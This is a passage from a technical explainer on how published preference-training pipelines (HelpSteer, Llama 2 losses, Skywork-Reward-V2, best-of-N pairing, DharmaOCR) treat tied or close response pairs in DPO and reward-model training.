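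Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response recorded as chosen, made translations and summaries worse. It also kept the model closer to its reference, which makes sense because the ideal margin on an evenly split pair is zero, and a zero margin keeps the relative probability of the two responses the same as in the reference model. The effect was strongest in translation, where half of the pairs were ties.

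With the tie-aware losses, adding ties no longer reduced performance, and the model still stayed closer to its reference. A developer can therefore keep ties to limit drift, although this doesn't show that ties improve responses. The method needs a record of which pairs are ties, which a forced choice doesn't provide. It also wouldn't help with the necklace pair, because annotators who clearly prefer opposite answers have no reason to mark a tie.

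## What published training pipelines do with close comparisons

Tie-aware losses need data that records ties, which developers seldom collect. Published recipes mostly use simpler rules that drop close pairs, give them less weight, or build pairs that are unlikely to be close. These rules reflect what developers thought was worth doing, but they are weaker evidence of whether it was, because the main results rarely compare a model trained without the close pairs with the same model trained on all the pairs.

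### Dropping close pairs from human data

In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators score each pair from −3 to 3, as NVIDIA later did for HelpSteer3. They left out zero to discourage neutral answers. They removed the 10% of pairs whose three closest scores differed by more than 2, then averaged those three scores for each remaining pair. They also dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, because they expected such labels to add noise. This left 7,118 of roughly 10,000 pairs.

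The two rules remove different kinds of pair. Annotators can't give a zero, so three scores within 2 of each other average about zero only if all three annotators chose "slightly better" but split two to one over which response was better. The running pair would often get scores like these. The rule about spread removes pairs like the necklace pair, which four annotators might score −2, −2, 2 and 2.

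However, the rules get worse at finding ties as the number of annotators grows. Suppose two responses are exactly equal, and each annotator picks one at random as slightly better:

| Annotators | Chance that the tied pair stays in the training data |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100% |

With five annotators, at least three always agree. The rule keeps only those three scores, so a three-to-two split looks like a unanimous slight preference. Averaging all five scores would give 0.2 or −0.2, which rounds to zero.

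For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues released the pairs whose scores average zero but did not train reward models on them. They also instructed annotators who considered two responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. If every annotator did this on the running pair, the scores would agree, the pair would stay in the training data, and the reward model would learn from it to favour short answers. The guidelines use "slightly better" for matters of personal preference too, so the same grade can describe a tie or a difference in taste.

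Data with many weak preferences can still be useful. HelpSteer3's multilingual part, where scores cluster around zero, had 8,063 pairs before those scored zero were removed. A reward model trained on this part alone scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads reward models. One trained on all four parts, about five times as much data, scored 78.5%. When the wrong answer became longer, the multilingual model's accuracy fell by 6.4 points, compared with 24.8 points for a model trained on the English parts. The instruction to break ties in favour of short answers may have contributed to this difference, but the multilingual part also had different prompts and annotators.

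Ratings and direct comparisons can identify different pairs as close. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response separately before comparing the two. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A developer who dropped every pair with equal ratings would lose those preferences.

### Giving weak preferences less weight

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) introduced a loss that uses the strength of each preference. NVIDIA's version of this loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward model's margin and $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". NVIDIA compared it with its own scaled loss, $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$, which has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times.

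When the reward model scores both responses equally, Llama 2's loss gives the three preference grades, from slight to strong, gradient weights of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, while the scaled loss gives them 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A slight preference therefore starts with about three quarters of the influence of a strong one under Llama 2's loss, and a third under the scaled loss.

On RewardBench, the ordinary loss and Llama 2's loss both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. The scaled loss also did best when training started from a model that had already learned to predict ratings, scoring 93.7%, compared with 93.0% for Llama 2's loss and 92.7% for the ordinary one. So a reward model may benefit slightly from giving weak preferences less weight. Wang and colleagues also judge the scaled loss best for DPO, but the differences are small. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.4%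 for the ordinary loss, 41.1% for Llama 2's and 41.0% for the scaled one, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

### Checking labels instead of measuring closeness

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from public datasets for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and kept 26 million. They chose which pairs to keep based much more on whether the label seemed right than on how close the comparison was.

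In the first stage, which produced about a million pairs over eight rounds, people carefully verified a small set of labels. The team then tested the current reward model on them. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to a verified label. For each verified pair, the team retrieved $k$ similar pairs from an unverified pool:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \leq 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

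The pipeline adds eight new pairs for a wrong prediction, four for a correct prediction made with 60% confidence, and one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Language models then label the new pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. Similarity is based on the prompt and a description of what a good answer needs, so the new pairs share a subject but are not necessarily close comparisons.

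The rule suits the Sami pair. If the reward model gets that pair wrong, the rule retrieves more pairs like it, and the mistake is probably the model's because the label was verified. But the rule would also retrieve four or eight pairs for the running pair, where the model has little to learn.

In the second stage, which covers the remaining millions of pairs, a pair needs no new label if the reward model gives its recorded label a probability above 50%. Otherwise, language models judge it. The team also trained a second reward model only on human-verified labels and used it to filter out labels it contradicted. The pair in the running example, at 50.07%, would pass the first check, and it would stay if the second model also favoured the recorded label, even slightly.

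In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding filtered pairs did. The team also reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and added them to the training data, which raised an 8B model's average across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing the labels on real ties would teach a model nothing, so many of the discarded labels were probably wrong. The tests support removing contradicted labels, but they didn't test close pairs separately.

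The 8B model trained with the reversed pairs led all the models in the team's comparison in five of RewardBench 2's six categories. In the sixth, Ties, which tests questions with several equally correct answers, the model scored 83.9 and the best rival scored 90.6. Forced choices may have taught the 8B model to separate equally good answers, but the gap may also reflect the rival's size, 70 billion parameters.

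More careful checking can also make a comparison less uncertain, since some pairs probably look close only because nobody has checked the facts. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their filtering raised the reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools, the score rose to 74.2.

### Best against worst

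Developers can also avoid most close comparisons when they build the pairs. They commonly sample $N$ responses to a prompt from the model, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the best and worst is 1.1 standard deviations with two samples, 2.3 with five and 5.5 with 200. The chance of a gap under half a standard deviation falls from 28% with two samples to less than 1% with five. But if all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, the standard deviation is small, and even the best and worst are close.

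Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that widening the quality gap between paired responses eventually stops helping. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and trained four models with DPO. When they paired the best response with the worst, results did not steadily improve as the number of samples grew, and often declined.

They then selected seven responses from each set of 200: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These make 21 pairings, and they trained each model on each pairing. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen response was always the best of 200.

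| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| At the mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

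The three studies of DPO data selection did not hold the chosen response fixed. When it was held fixed at a good response, every model did worst when the rejected response was nearly as good. Improving the chosen response also helped. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairs two standard deviations apart gave a win rate of 38.8% when the chosen response was at the mean, 43.7% at one standard deviation above it and 47.8% at two. Large gaps therefore help both because the responses contrast more and because the chosen response tends to be better.

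Xiao and colleagues suspect that the worst responses cause overfitting, because training on them gave the lowest loss without the best results. They recommend taking the chosen response from all the samples but using the lowest-scoring of only five as the rejected one. They treat this as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. On a bell curve, the lowest of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the table suggests that the difference matters little. With 400 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% using this method, compared with 42.0% when trained on the best and worst responses. An earlier project had reached 48.2% with five samples, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding the worst response rather than from the extra sampling.

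Pairs of responses with a wide gap in reward can also differ in many irrelevant ways, such as length or layout. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore use a measure that favors pairs that differ a lot in reward but little in other ways. Choosing pairs by this measure improved results on three benchmarks. Near-duplicates of equal quality would still score badly.

### What a reward model learns from such pairs

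Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what reward these pairs teach. They start with a simplified case in which the chosen response is the best of $N$ and the rejected one is a separate random sample. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than $y$. If each individual response is rare, the learned margin between $y$ and $y'$ is approximately

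$$(N-1)\,\log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

The ranking of the two responses is correct, but the margin depends on how many sampled responses fall between them, not on how much better one is. With $N = 5$, a response at the 90th percentile beats one at the 45th by 2.8, whatever the difference in quality. If a harmful response is at the 50th percentile and an acceptable one is at the 51st, the margin is only 0.08, which gives the acceptable one a 52% probability of being preferred, so a very important difference looks like a near-tie. Consistent with this, Pukdee and colleagues found that a reward model for safety became more accurate when they added more low-scoring responses to the sampling pool.

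In practice, both responses usually come from the same $N$ samples. The learned reward then approaches the simplified one as $N$ grows, if something limits the size of the rewards. Without a limit, the margins would keep growing, because the better response wins every time.

A larger $N$ widens the margins but leaves few comparisons between middling responses. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, reward models trained with $N = 2$ were up to 10 points more accurate than those trained with $N = 8$. With few pairs, larger values of $N$ did better. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, but required twice as many responses. Avoiding close pairs therefore makes most sense when labels cost more than responses. Skywork-Reward-V2 supplied both the training labels and the correct answers for that test, so even the closest pairs were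 labeled correctly by the test's standard. A large $N$ might have a bigger advantage with human labels, which are less reliable on close pairs.

### A worked case from document transcription

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train small models that transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, so that they would stop getting stuck and repeating the same text. Each of the 23,726 pages had four model transcriptions and one reference transcription, which made ten candidate pairs per page and 237,260 in total.

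A language model scored each transcription from 0 to 1,000 on four criteria, and the team averaged the scores. If the better transcription scored at least 900, the pair needed a gap of at least 200. If it scored from 800 to 899, the gap had to be at least 400. The team dropped the pair if both scores were below 800. Some invented scores show the effect:

| Scores | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 960 and 700 | 260 | Keep |
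| 960 and 850 | 110 | Drop |
| 880 and 600 | 280 | Drop |
| 880 and 400 | 480 | Keep |
| 780 and 100 | 680 | Drop |

These rules and further quality checks left 49,170 pairs, about 21% of the candidates. As the last row shows, a pair with a large gap could still be excluded if it lacked a good transcription to learn from. Cardoso and colleagues cite Selective DPO for this rule, but that method ranks pairs by held-out loss, not response quality.

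Dropping close pairs suits the goal of reducing runaway repetition. A transcription that repeats itself endlessly scores far below a good one, so close pairs would contain few examples of the fault. After DPO, the share of the 496 test pages with runaway repetition fell from 1.01% to 0.40% (five pages to two) for the main 7B model and from 1.61% to 0.20% (eight pages to one) for the main 3B model. Transcription quality barely changed. The main results compare each model before and after DPO, so they don't separate the effect of dropping close pairs from the effect of training on repetitive text as the rejected response.
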